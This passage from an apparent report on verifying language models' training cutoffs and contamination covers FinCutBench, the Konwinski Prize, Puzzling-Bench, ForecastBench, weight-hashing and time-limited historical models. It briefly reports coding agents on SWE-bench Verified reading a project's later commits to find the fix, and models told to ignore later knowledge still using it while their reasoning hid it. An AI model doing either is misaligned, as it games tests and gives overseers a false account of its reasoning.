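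They tested 13 base models, which had been pretrained but not trained further. On average, the implied year was about ten months from the known end of the pretraining data. The year was correct for four models, too early for eight, and a year late for OLMo2-7B. When they added a month to the prompt, the average error fell to nine months, but the estimate for OLMo2-7B was January 2029, five years late.

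The method from *Dated Data*, applied to Wikipedia text, had an average error of 2.71 years on the same models. The comparison is a little unfair, because that method dates text from only one source, which may be older than the rest of the training data. An average error of ten months is too large to settle whether a model's data ended before or after a particular test.

The experiments help explain why a model's own answer is poor evidence. Before fine-tuning, the OLMo2 models gave different years when prompts were worded differently. Afterwards they consistently answered 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning data. A system prompt giving another year changed the answer to that year 94.6% of the time, but changed the year implied by verb tenses only 1.7% of the time.

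That stability makes the tense test harder to manipulate but also less sensitive to later training. When van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on text with altered years, the implied year moved to the intended year in only one of them. A developer could therefore add months of newer data after pretraining without changing the implied year.

### Measured dates after the stated ones

For each month from January 2023 to September 2026, FinCutBench contains 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public that month, such as interest-rate decisions. The model must choose one of four options, which prevents refusals from concealing its knowledge. Li and colleagues fit each model's monthly accuracy with a curve that starts at a high level, declines steadily and then stays at a low level. They call the first month at the low level the boundary.

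To check whether later questions were harder, they gave the same questions to older Qwen2.5 models, released before the period this comparison covers. Between the first four months and the last four, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell by 50.2 percentage points, while the older models' fell by 3.9. Harder questions can therefore explain only a small part of GPT-6 Astra's drop. *LLMLagBench* has no such comparison, though one would have helped to explain the shared drop in February 2023.

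The measured boundary matched the stated knowledge cutoff for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both had a boundary in June, later than the cutoffs OpenAI gives for them, which are 16 February 2026 and 30 April 2026. When Li and colleagues repeated the calculation 1,000 times on resampled questions, the boundary for GPT-6 Astra was always within a month of June. For GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the repeats gave a date between March and June, still later than the stated cutoff.

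OpenAI reported in its own form that crawling ran up to May and some data came from as late as August, so the result for GPT-6 Astra is unsurprising. The company's knowledge cutoff seems to be a cautious statement about what users can rely on, not the date of the last data. Another possible explanation, which applies to any model on a company's servers, is that the weights Li and colleagues tested were newer than the ones OpenAI released in July and September. They ran these tests in late October, and they acknowledge that a company may update a model under the same name.

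Boundaries can also differ between closely related models. Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.5-122B came out eight days apart, but their boundaries are April and December 2025, respectively. The December date is uncertain, with most repeats falling between February 2025 and January 2026. Li and colleagues found no significant decline for the smallest Qwen3.5 model tested.

### Later data that leaves no trace

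All these methods find the point where a model's knowledge becomes thin, which tends to be earlier than the end of its training data because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. A developer who stops collecting text in June will have only the first reports of something that happened in May, without the later articles, encyclopedia entries and passing mentions. Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before its stated cutoff of June 2026.

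A measurement can miss several months of later training data, as the results for Haiku 4.5 show. Anthropic states that the model's training data runs to July 2025, but Li and colleagues put the boundary at February. The model answered 37.0% of the questions for January correctly and 27.2% of those for February, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy did not recover lastingly over the next five months, which the stated training data also covers. The estimated boundary was less stable than for most models, but even the latest date in its range, April 2025, is three months before July.

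A handful of late documents would be even harder to detect. If a developer trains a model on text that contains the answers to four of a month's 200 questions, and the model guesses on the rest, its expected score for that month rises from 25% to 26.5%. Chance alone typically moves a score based on 200 guesses by about 3 points. A leaked benchmark contains no financial news, so a developer could train a model on it in August without changing the model's answers to these questions.

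The measurements are better at showing that a stated cutoff is too early. If a model correctly answers many questions about events after that date, without a search tool or any way to infer the answers, its training must have included later information. A few correct answers are not enough. Pęzik and colleagues found that one model got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, which they attributed to lucky guesses and scoring errors.

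In the invented timeline, if developer B's model could answer most questions about the news from April, some of its training data must have come from after the stated cutoff of 28 February. Even if the model could not answer any questions about events after February, B could still have trained it on a copy of the test.

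## Tests written after the model is frozen, from 2024

A tester does not need to know a model's training cutoff if the model's weights were final before the test questions existed. The tester copies the model's files, or records their hash, before writing or collecting the questions. In December 2024, a prize for models that write code used this design on a large scale.

### The Konwinski Prize

SWE-bench gives a model the code of a real project and a GitHub issue, which reports a bug or requests a feature. The model must then change the code so that it passes a set of automatic checks. SWE-bench publishes its questions, so anyone can train on them. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, pointed out in *Konwinski Prize* (2024) that keeping the questions private would not have solved this problem, because the issues and their fixes come from public projects that most models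 train on anyway.

Konwinski's team therefore adapted SWE-bench's method to collect issues after entries had closed. *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that Konwinski offered $1 million of his own money to the first person whose open model scored 90%, and at least $50,000 for the best entry if none did. The first round had four stages.

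1. By 12 March 2025, teams uploaded their programs to Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions. Only open-source code and open-weight models could take part.
2. Kaggle closed the competition to new entries.
3. The organisers collected issues that people had opened on GitHub after the deadline.
4. Kaggle ran the entries on those issues, with no internet connection.

Konwinski (2025), in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, counted 616 teams and hoped to announce the first winners on 11 June. The result came on 23 July. Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* reports that Eduardo Rocha de Andrade won the $50,000 prize by solving 7.5% of the problems.

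That number is low partly because of the scoring. Under Kaggle's formula, a correct fix earned one point, a wrong fix lost one point, and skipping an issue cost a ten-thousandth of a point. The total was then divided by the number of issues. A program did best by attempting only the issues it was fairly sure of. The winning score was about 0.0582, which fits 9 correct fixes, 2 wrong ones and 109 skipped issues:

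```
(9 - 2 - 109 × 0.0001) / 120 = 0.0582
```

If so, the winner was right on most of the issues it attempted, and 7.5% is its share of all 120.

At the time, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 75%. Konwinski told TechCrunch that he did not yet know whether this gap came from contamination in SWE-bench or from the difficulty of collecting new issues. He also said the big companies' largest models, which the prize excluded, would have scored differently. The prize also limited the computing power each entry could use.

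Later evidence suggests that contamination accounts for only a small part of the gap. *BenchChecker* (2026) recalculates the scores of the ten leading systems on SWE-bench Verified after removing the questions it identifies as contaminated. The scores fall by at most 11.8% of their original value, which would turn 75% into about 66%. All ten systems lose more than 20% on harder problems, which would take a programmer one to four hours, and less than 10% on shorter ones. On Multi-SWE-bench, which uses other programming languages, the overall loss is as high as 55.9%. Removing questions cannot correct for all contamination, because a model that has trained on a project's whole history may also do better on that project's other questions.

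Faulty checks may explain more of it. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes problems whose checks require details missing from the issue. A model trained on the problem is more likely to supply those details. No model can have learned them in training for a new issue, so a sensible fix may fail. OpenAI had paid people to remove faulty questions when it created SWE-bench Verified, and evidently some remained. A test assembled in a few months from the latest issues could easily contain more, which would make its scores too low.

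A second round would have helped to separate these explanations, and in March 2025 Konwinski wrote that he was already working on the next phase. The 7.5% result came from small open models from early 2025, so it doesn't show what models can do now.

### Offline entries and open doors

Because Kaggle ran the entries itself, the test questions never went to a developer's servers. First Proof, by contrast, had to send its questions to the companies whose models it tested. Kaggle also held the files for each entry, so it knew which weights had produced the answers and could rerun the same entry.

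Keeping the model offline during the test matters as much as freezing its weights. An issue opened in April may have a public fix by May, and a model whose weights were frozen in March can still find that fix if it can search the web in June.

Disconnecting the machine is not always enough, because the test itself may contain the answer. In September 2025 researchers at Meta reported that some AI agents working on SWE-bench Verified had looked through a project's stored history and found commits made after the date of the issue, including the fix. The organisers of a coding test therefore also have to delete that history.

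Outsiders still have to trust Kaggle not to have accepted a late change to an entry. A list of the entries' hashes, timestamped on the day of the deadline, would remove that need. Outsiders also have to trust GitHub's dates, although a false date would be hard to hide on a busy public project. A new issue may also describe an old bug, which is a more realistic problem. If somebody had discussed the bug on a forum, or fixed it in their own copy of the code, a model could have trained on the solution before anyone opened the issue.

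### Questions dated after a cutoff

Few organisers can persuade leading companies to hand over their weights, so the usual substitute is a rolling benchmark. Its organisers keep adding dated questions and score each model only on questions newer than its training cutoff.

LiveCodeBench, which appeared in 2024, collects dated problems from programming contests so that a model can be tested on problems published after it was frozen. Jain, Han and colleagues plotted models' scores by the month each problem came out. One DeepSeek model did much worse on problems that the contest site LeetCode published from September 2023 onward, around the time of the model's own release, which suggests that it had trained on some of the older problems.

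The strength of such a test depends on which date begins the window. Suppose a developer releases a model's weights for download on 1 September, and the questions come from contests held in October. Anyone who saved the weights in September can run the test on them, so it is as strong as the Konwinski Prize. If a company instead offers a model only through its own servers and states a cutoff of 30 June, a test using July's questions is only as reliable as that stated date. October's questions would be better only if the company had not updated the model since September.

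### Fifty-six puzzles

*Puzzling-Bench*, from November 2026, shows how little can be learned from a short window after a model's training cutoff. It consists of 23,777 puzzles posted on the website Puzzling Stack Exchange between 2014 and 30 June 2026, of which 254 date from 1 May 2026 or later. Six of the nine models tested have a stated cutoff before May 2026. The other three have a stated cutoff of June 2026, so the benchmark has no puzzles from after their cutoff.

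The main comparison uses 255 puzzles without pictures, including all 56 recent puzzles that met its conditions and 163 from 2020 or earlier. Every model did worse on the recent ones.

| Model | Stated cutoff before May 2026 | 2020 or earlier | From May 2026 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | no | 66.7% | 60.7% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | yes | 63.6% | 56.0% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | yes | 61.3% | 53.6% | 8 |
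| GPT-6.1 Sol | yes | 76.7% | 66.7% | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | yes | 63.6% | 53.5% | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | yes | 29.6% | 19.6% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | no | 49.7% | 33.9% | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | yes | 54.9% | 36.5% | 18 |
| Grok 4.7 | no | 56.5% | 32.0% | 24 |

Most of these drops could be chance. The standard error measures how far a score typically strays because of which questions happened to be in the test. For a model that solves half of all such puzzles, the standard error on 56 of them is

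```
sqrt(0.5 × 0.5 / 56) = 0.067
```

or about 7 percentage points. On the 163 old puzzles it is about 4 points. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is the square root of 0.067² + 0.039², or about 8 points. A drop has to be roughly twice that size before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and only the three largest qualify.

Two of those three belong to Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7, whose stated cutoffs are later than most of the "new" puzzles. This weakens the case that the drops are a sign of contamination but doesn't rule it out. Old puzzles have had years to spread to other websites, so a model may have learned them better even if its training data runs to June. Recent puzzles could instead be harder, especially for weaker models, and *Puzzling-Bench* cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

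At least one of the six models with earlier cutoffs, GPT-5.6 Sol, may have trained on puzzles from May, because FinCutBench placed the end of its knowledge in June 2026.

*Puzzling-Bench* also includes a small check that does not depend on differences in difficulty between text puzzles. The researchers took 100 puzzles with pictures and asked the questions without showing the pictures. A model that had memorised the old puzzles might still solve those, but not the recent ones. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 25.5% of the oldest group without the picture and 31.6% of the recent group, which shows no sign of memorisation. With only 20 recent puzzles, the check could have detected only a strong effect.

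Waiting for more puzzles is slow. Detecting a 5-point drop requires a standard error of about 2.5 points, which takes at least 400 recent puzzles, even with unlimited old ones for comparison. The 56 in the test came from two months, so collecting 400 at the same rate would take more than 14 months. By then most of the models would have successors with later cutoffs, and collection would have to start again. When companies collected training data until a year before release, a rolling benchmark had a year of questions on release day. With a June cutoff and a September release, it has at most three months of questions.

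### Forecasts

Questions about future events don't need a training cutoff. If a model gives its answer on Monday and the event happens on Friday, nobody can have trained the model on the outcome. The model doesn't have to be frozen and can search the web, because no page yet reports what happened. Only the answer has to be fixed before the event, so a company can take part without handing over its weights.

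The Forecasting Research Institute has run a test of this kind, ForecastBench, since 2024. The institute compiles a new set of questions every two weeks. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where people already estimate the chances of events. A program generates the others from regularly updated data, such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts. These questions are about whether a figure will be higher on a certain date, from a week to ten years ahead. Each model has to give a probability for every question by a deadline, and the institute scores the forecasts as the outcomes arrive.

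The score is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a model gives an event an 80% chance, its score for that question is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Models had been improving steadily, and the institute projected that they would match the superforecasters around the end of 2026. GPT-4.5 is now an old model, so the gap may have changed since 2025.

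ForecastBench guarantees only that the outcome was not in the model's training data. Some models receive the current market estimate along with the question, and can do well by repeating it. This is not contamination, but it gives the model credit for the crowd's skill. A few outcomes may also be known to some people before they are public. A statistics office often knows last month's inflation figure several days before releasing it, so a careful organiser would ask about a month that has not ended.

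A company may also replace its model between the question and the outcome, and almost certainly will if the question has a one-year horizon. The stored forecast remains valid because nobody can improve it afterwards, but the score may describe a model that people can no longer use. The organiser can prove that no forecast changed after the event by publishing a timestamped hash of all the forecasts on the day of the deadline.

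### Which model answered

Even when a model's weights are public, a reported score may come from a different version. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced that one version, Maverick, had reached second place on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta disclosed in small print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which it had not released and which gave long, cheerful answers full of emojis. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

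LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to voters. The label was misleading, but Meta had disclosed the difference, though not prominently. With a published hash of the tested weights, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have seen at once that it was not the model that had been tested.

Testers can identify a model on a company's servers only by the name that the service returns. The logs of *Puzzling-Bench* record both the model requested and the model the service reported using for its October runs. The logs for its earlier runs of three Claude models lack this information. There is no reason to suspect that a service substituted another model, but the logs could not rule this out, since a service can attach any name to an answer.

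*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to check whether a service offering an open-weight model is running the official weights. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted machine running those weights. Language models' answers are partly random, so the two will rarely give identical answers even if their weights are the same. The tester therefore collects several answers to each prompt from both and measures whether the two groups differ by more than chance would explain. With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting an altered model. In 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that did not match those from Meta's weights.

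Such a mismatch may come from compressed weights or a mistake in the settings rather than from dishonesty. Whatever the cause, it shows that a score from one service may not apply to another that uses the same model name.

The method is less useful when the weights are secret, because the tester has no trusted copy. Testers can save a model's answers in March and compare them with new ones in June. A clear difference would prove that something had changed, though it could be the system prompt instead of the weights. Finding no difference would be weak evidence that nothing had changed. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that tests based only on text often miss compressed models, and that a company can evade them by switching models for only some requests. If it switched one request in ten, a tester who collected ten answers per prompt would get about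 one from the substitute model. A company could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the model it claims to serve. Token probabilities allow a stronger test, but many companies don't provide them.

### Tying an answer to hashed weights

A more reliable approach is for the company to supply, with each answer, evidence that the answer came from weights with a particular hash. If developer A in the invented timeline offered its model only on its own servers, this would solve A's problem. The researchers would not need a copy of the weights if every answer in June came with proof that it was produced by the weights A hashed on 1 March.

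There are three main ways to produce such evidence, and their costs differ enormously.

The proof that requires the least computation is a short fingerprint of the model's calculation. *TOPLOC* (Ong and colleagues, 2025) has the service save a compressed record of some of the numbers inside the model as it writes. A checker with the same weights repeats the calculation and compares the result with the record. The record uses 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer. In the paper's experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. But the checker needs the weights, so a company with a secret model would have to give them to an auditor it trusts.

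A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted auditor. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) proved a calculation by a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. That time may be acceptable for one important answer, but a coding agent may call its model dozens of times for each problem. For a test of 120 problems with 50 calls each, the proofs would take about two months on the same equipment at 15 minutes per call, and longer for the leading models, which are far larger.

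Secure hardware is fast enough for daily use. It holds the model in a protected area, and the chip signs a statement listing the software and weights it loaded. Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured the protected mode of NVIDIA's H100 chip and found that it usually slowed language models by less than 7%, with almost no slowdown for large models. As with secure hardware for training, the user has to trust the chip's maker and the physical security of the machine.

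Whichever method the company uses, the evidence has to cover the system prompt and the tools as well as the weights. A search tool is the hardest to deal with because, even if the company proves that a certain program sent a query and received a page, the page may contain the answer. The search tool has to be off for a test whose answers are already public.

### Comparing one year's questions with the next

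New questions prevent contamination but make scores harder to compare from year to year. If the best entry solves 7.5% of the issues one year and 15% the next, the models may have improved or the issues may have been easier. Testing the newer models on the old questions would not show which, because those questions have been public for a year and the models may have trained on them.

The best way to tell real progress from easier questions is to give the new questions to an old model. Suppose the winning score in a coding prize rises from about 7% one year to 15% the next, on a new set of issues. If last year's winner also solves 7% of the new issues, the two sets are about equally hard for that model, and the rise is probably real progress. If it solves 14%, most of the rise comes from easier questions. Li and colleagues used older Qwen models this way to check the difficulty of FinCutBench.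 ForecastBench makes a similar adjustment by estimating each question's difficulty from the scores of all the forecasters who answered it.

Small test sets give imprecise scores. With 120 issues and a score of 7.5%, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so a second test of the same ability could easily give 5% or 10%. Models' answers also vary from run to run. *Puzzling-Bench* gave GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 the same 215 puzzles twice, with identical prompts. Their overall scores changed by at most 1.4 points, but between 9 and 13 puzzles went from right to wrong, and a similar number went from wrong to right.

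Failed runs can distort the comparison too. In *Puzzling-Bench*, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 each exceeded the ten-minute limit on 20 puzzles, and their scores exclude those puzzles. In an earlier scoring, Grok's accuracy fell from 55.0% to 50.6% when the researchers obtained answers for 26 of its failed puzzles, because a model tends to run out of time on the puzzles it finds hardest. An organiser who cannot repeat a test with fresh questions has to decide beforehand how to count failed runs.

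Organisers can easily keep an old model when they hold its files, as Kaggle did. If the model is on a company's servers, the company may withdraw it before the next set of questions is ready. A hash of its weights would still prove that the model had existed, but nobody outside the company could run it again.

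## Testing on the past: backtests and models trained only on old text

A forecast made before an event is safe from contamination, but the forecaster has to wait for the outcome. Researchers who want a result sooner run a backtest. They pick a past date, limit the model to information from before it, and ask about events that have happened since. Traders have long tested strategies this way. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a financial backtest should cover a long period, because markets change and a few months may not separate skill from luck. Other researchers want to test originality. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

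All of this requires a model with no information about what happened next. A timestamp on the weights seldom helps, because researchers usually build the model long after the events. A model built before the events would work, but it would be much weaker than current models, and for events as old as the Second World War no such language model exists.

### Three leaks in a backtest

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways in which later knowledge gets into a backtest. One is the choice of questions, because a backtest can include only questions whose answers are already known. Suppose a time traveller from 2035 who knows the answer asks you whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because in 2035 nobody could yet know that it was no. Similarly, someone in 2021 could have asked whether Queen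 Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a backtest run in 2025 could include that question only if she had already died.

Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers like this. They recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the day of the test.

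Questions written afterwards from news reports are worse, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One dataset asks whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. Paleka and colleagues measured the problem by training DeBERTa, a small model released in 2021, on earlier questions from the dataset without giving it any news. It then answered over 80% of the later yes-or-no questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. On questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold, it scored only 55% and 59%. DeBERTa was released before the events, so it must have learned to infer the outcomes from the question writers' habits.

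A search tool is another source of leaks, even when the tester restricts it to pages from before a certain date. Publishers edit pages and add sidebars and comments without changing the date. A search for "Nihon Hidankyo", limited to pages from January through September 2024, returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

Even when every page has the right date, today's search engine ranks the results, and that ranking may reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 brought up the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. Paleka and colleagues can't prove that later events caused this ranking, but they found several similar cases. Filtering out pages that mention later events doesn't solve the ranking problem. A simple word-matching search would,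 but it would probably find less useful pages.

The third leak is through inexact cutoffs. GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and normally responded that it had no information about a meeting that year between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of 15 November. This could have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. A clearer example, which involves no training, is the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude, which reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was then November 2024.

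Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof these flaws inflated any published result. But anyone who reports good backtest results has to rule the flaws out.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to answer as if it were an earlier date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. About 200 of the questions had been settled before every model's cutoff, and the rest were settled after every model's cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups.

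Without the instruction, the models did much better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of this gap overall. It worked best for business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst for politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Elections and wars get far more coverage, which may make their outcomes harder to suppress.

The newer questions might simply have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, a period they placed after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek's Brier score was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204 (lower is better). On questions later than both cutoffs, DeepSeek was slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21. This is good evidence of leakage, but it depends on DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff, which, according to Qian and colleagues, the developer has never stated publicly. The comparison also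 doesn't show how much of the remaining 52% came from leakage and how much from harder questions.

Reading the model's reasoning doesn't expose the problem. Models trained to reason at length wrote explanations free of later facts 98.8% of the time, slightly more often than the other models. Yet the gap between their scores on old and new questions was larger, at 0.097 compared with 0.067 for the other models.

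Qian and colleagues found something similar with FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest rates. For example, they asked for the inflation rate in June 2023 and offered 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%. In another version, each value appeared twice, once with a claim to already know the outcome and once as a prediction. They then repeated that version with an instruction to assume the date was 31 May 2023.

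With no date given, GPT-5 claimed prior knowledge of 39% of the facts. With the instruction, this fell to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed. A researcher who saw only the second set of answers might have mistaken them for very good forecasts.

Discarding the facts that a model claims to know doesn't work either. In a version that asked GPT-5 to recall each value, it claimed to know 38%. Of the facts it claimed not to know, it still got 61% right, where guessing would give about 27%. (These accuracy figures leave out facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value.)

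### Models that never read the future

If a model can't be made to forget, researchers can train a new one only on text from before a chosen date. *Time Machine GPT* (Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues, 2024) presents an early series of twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026). *Wieszcz-XIX* describes a similar effort with Polish text from before 1918.

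In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), He, Lv and colleagues built two families of models for finance, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT. They trained the first models on 7 billion tokens of text from before 2000, then continued training year by year to 2024 on another 65 billion, saving a version for each year. Someone backtesting a strategy for 2009 can use the 2008 version. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) does the same on a larger scale with monthly versions.

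Even the tokenizer can leak information from after a model's cutoff date. If its vocabulary includes a word that became common only in 2020, a model "from 2015" already has a token for that word. *SciTBERT* (2026), a family of models for scientific text, therefore uses a new tokenizer for each year and trains each model from scratch.

Other researchers have trained models on much older text. A University of Zurich team that includes economic historians announced Ranke-4B, a family of models for studying how people of a period wrote and thought. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on books, newspapers, patents and court decisions from before 1931, the public-domain cutoff in the United States. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained mostly on books in Harvard's library.

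| Model | Weights | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | similar to an early GPT-2 | 7 billion tokens, plus 65 billion after 1999 | every year, 1999–2024 |
| *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* | up to 4 billion | 1 trillion tokens | every month, 2013–2024 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939, 1946 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
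| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 |

He and colleagues used their models to estimate how much later knowledge helps in one kind of backtest. They had several models convert news headlines into numbers, then used those numbers to predict share prices the next day. The risk-adjusted returns from ChronoBERT were comparable to those from Llama 3.1, a much larger model with no such time limit. The researchers concluded that later knowledge gave a modest advantage here, but stressed that the advantage depends on the model and the task. This result doesn't conflict with FinDendro's, because the models there had to name the outcome itself.

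### How later text gets in

According to daily.dev's summary of Ranke-4B, the models cannot access later information because their training data contains none, but this is true only if every document is dated correctly.

Catalogues often get dates wrong. Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM when Czechoslovakia was founded, and it answered 1918, five years after its cutoff. They traced the answer to a likely source, a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*. The series began in 1882, and the catalogue can list a series under its first year, so later volumes passed the date filter. An early version of the model had also learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. Luo and colleagues haven't found the source of a third leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

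A correctly dated book may also contain newer text. A model trained on London English from 1800 to 1875 sometimes outputs "Digitized by Google". Levine and colleagues warn about modern introductions and footnotes in old texts, and Luo and colleagues had to remove library stamps and web addresses.

Software that converts page images to text makes many mistakes with old print. In an experiment by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple clean-up raised this to 70%. Newer AI systems read the pages more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts. Levine and colleagues are building their own transcription system partly for this reason.

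The last route is later training, in which a model learns to answer questions. talkie first learned from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Its makers then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate its answers, and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this inevitably makes its behaviour less true to the period. For example, a smaller version wrote in listicles after the process.

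Other teams limit what the modern model can contribute. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* uses GPT-5-nano only to discard examples that contain time-sensitive facts. Luo and colleagues allow an answer to use only words from one passage of an old source, plus a short list of common words such as "the". This rule is much stricter, but modern models still wrote the first thousand questions and helped choose which answers to keep. Their remaining influence is more likely to affect the trained model's style than to give it knowledge of 1914.

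The Zurich team is also cautious about dates. When a forum user reported seeing "huge temporal mislabeling problems" in services such as Google Books, a member of the team replied that they drop documents with doubtful dates and use the latest date when there are several (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025). During training, they also check that the model learns facts from before the cutoff and none from after it.

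### Asking the model about the future

Most leak tests work like that last check. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) asks versions of ChronoGPT to name the winners of six US presidential elections. The 1999 version got 1992 right and all five later elections wrong, answering "Bill Clinton" for both 2000 and 2008. This is evidence against widespread leaks, but six questions are too few to tell us much about isolated ones.

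Luo and colleagues asked each model about 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines, including when each event happened, and used a modern model to grade the answers. Strict grading required the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question, while lenient grading required only the detail. The table gives both results, strict first. GPT-1900 and TimeCapsuleLLM are smaller models built by other people.

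| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM showed no knowledge of later events, which is no evidence that its training text excluded them, because it showed almost no knowledge of earlier events either. The finance models have the same problem. Qian and colleagues found that three families of small time-limited models, including ChronoGPT's, scored close to chance on facts from both before and after their cutoffs.

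talkie's result is more informative, but it also shows how much such a test can miss. Strict grading found no leaks, although Levine and colleagues report that the model knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the war. They also print an answer that names Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and lists three of his laws. (Their text attributes it to an earlier, smaller version, and the caption to the released one.) If talkie recalls only a third to a half of the events it probably read about many times, it will recall far fewer of those that slipped in once or twice. A low score therefore can't show that the training text was clean.

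A model's name is poor evidence of its training cutoff too. GPT-1900's maker, mhla, discloses in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the standard base model "includes some post-1900 data" and offers a separate version without it. Luo and colleagues list the standard model's cutoff as 1900.

### Rediscovering a known result

A small leak matters more in some tests than in others. In a backtest with a thousand questions, five leaked answers hardly change the average score. But if a model trained on text up to 1911 produced the equations of general relativity, a single misdated physics journal in its training data could explain the result.

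Even a perfectly dated collection would contain much of the groundwork for general relativity. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and was writing about gravity by 1907, so the model would have to finish a theory already under way. That would still be an extraordinary achievement, but a different one from inventing the theory alone. The people running the test also know the answer, and could steer the model through their prompts or by rewarding attempts that move in the right direction. mhla's plan for a physics version of GPT-1900 ends with a stage called "discovery RL" (reinforcement learning). Anyone judging a discovery from that stage would need to see exactly what earned a reward.

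The results so far are modest. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. All the correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. In the best case, one of the models, talkie, was given a function that shifts each letter of a message five places forward and wrote the function that shifts it back, by changing a plus sign to a minus. A leak is unlikely to explain this, because a 1930s book that slipped into the training data would contain no Python.

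Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, used simple arithmetic instead of old books to test whether models the size of GPT-2 could work out the concept of zero without examples of it. None could, even those first trained on ordinary language. The models improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples, and those trained on language needed about half as many. A failure like this is easier to trust than a success, because leaked knowledge would have made the task easier. The result is weak evidence about today's much larger models.

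### What open data adds

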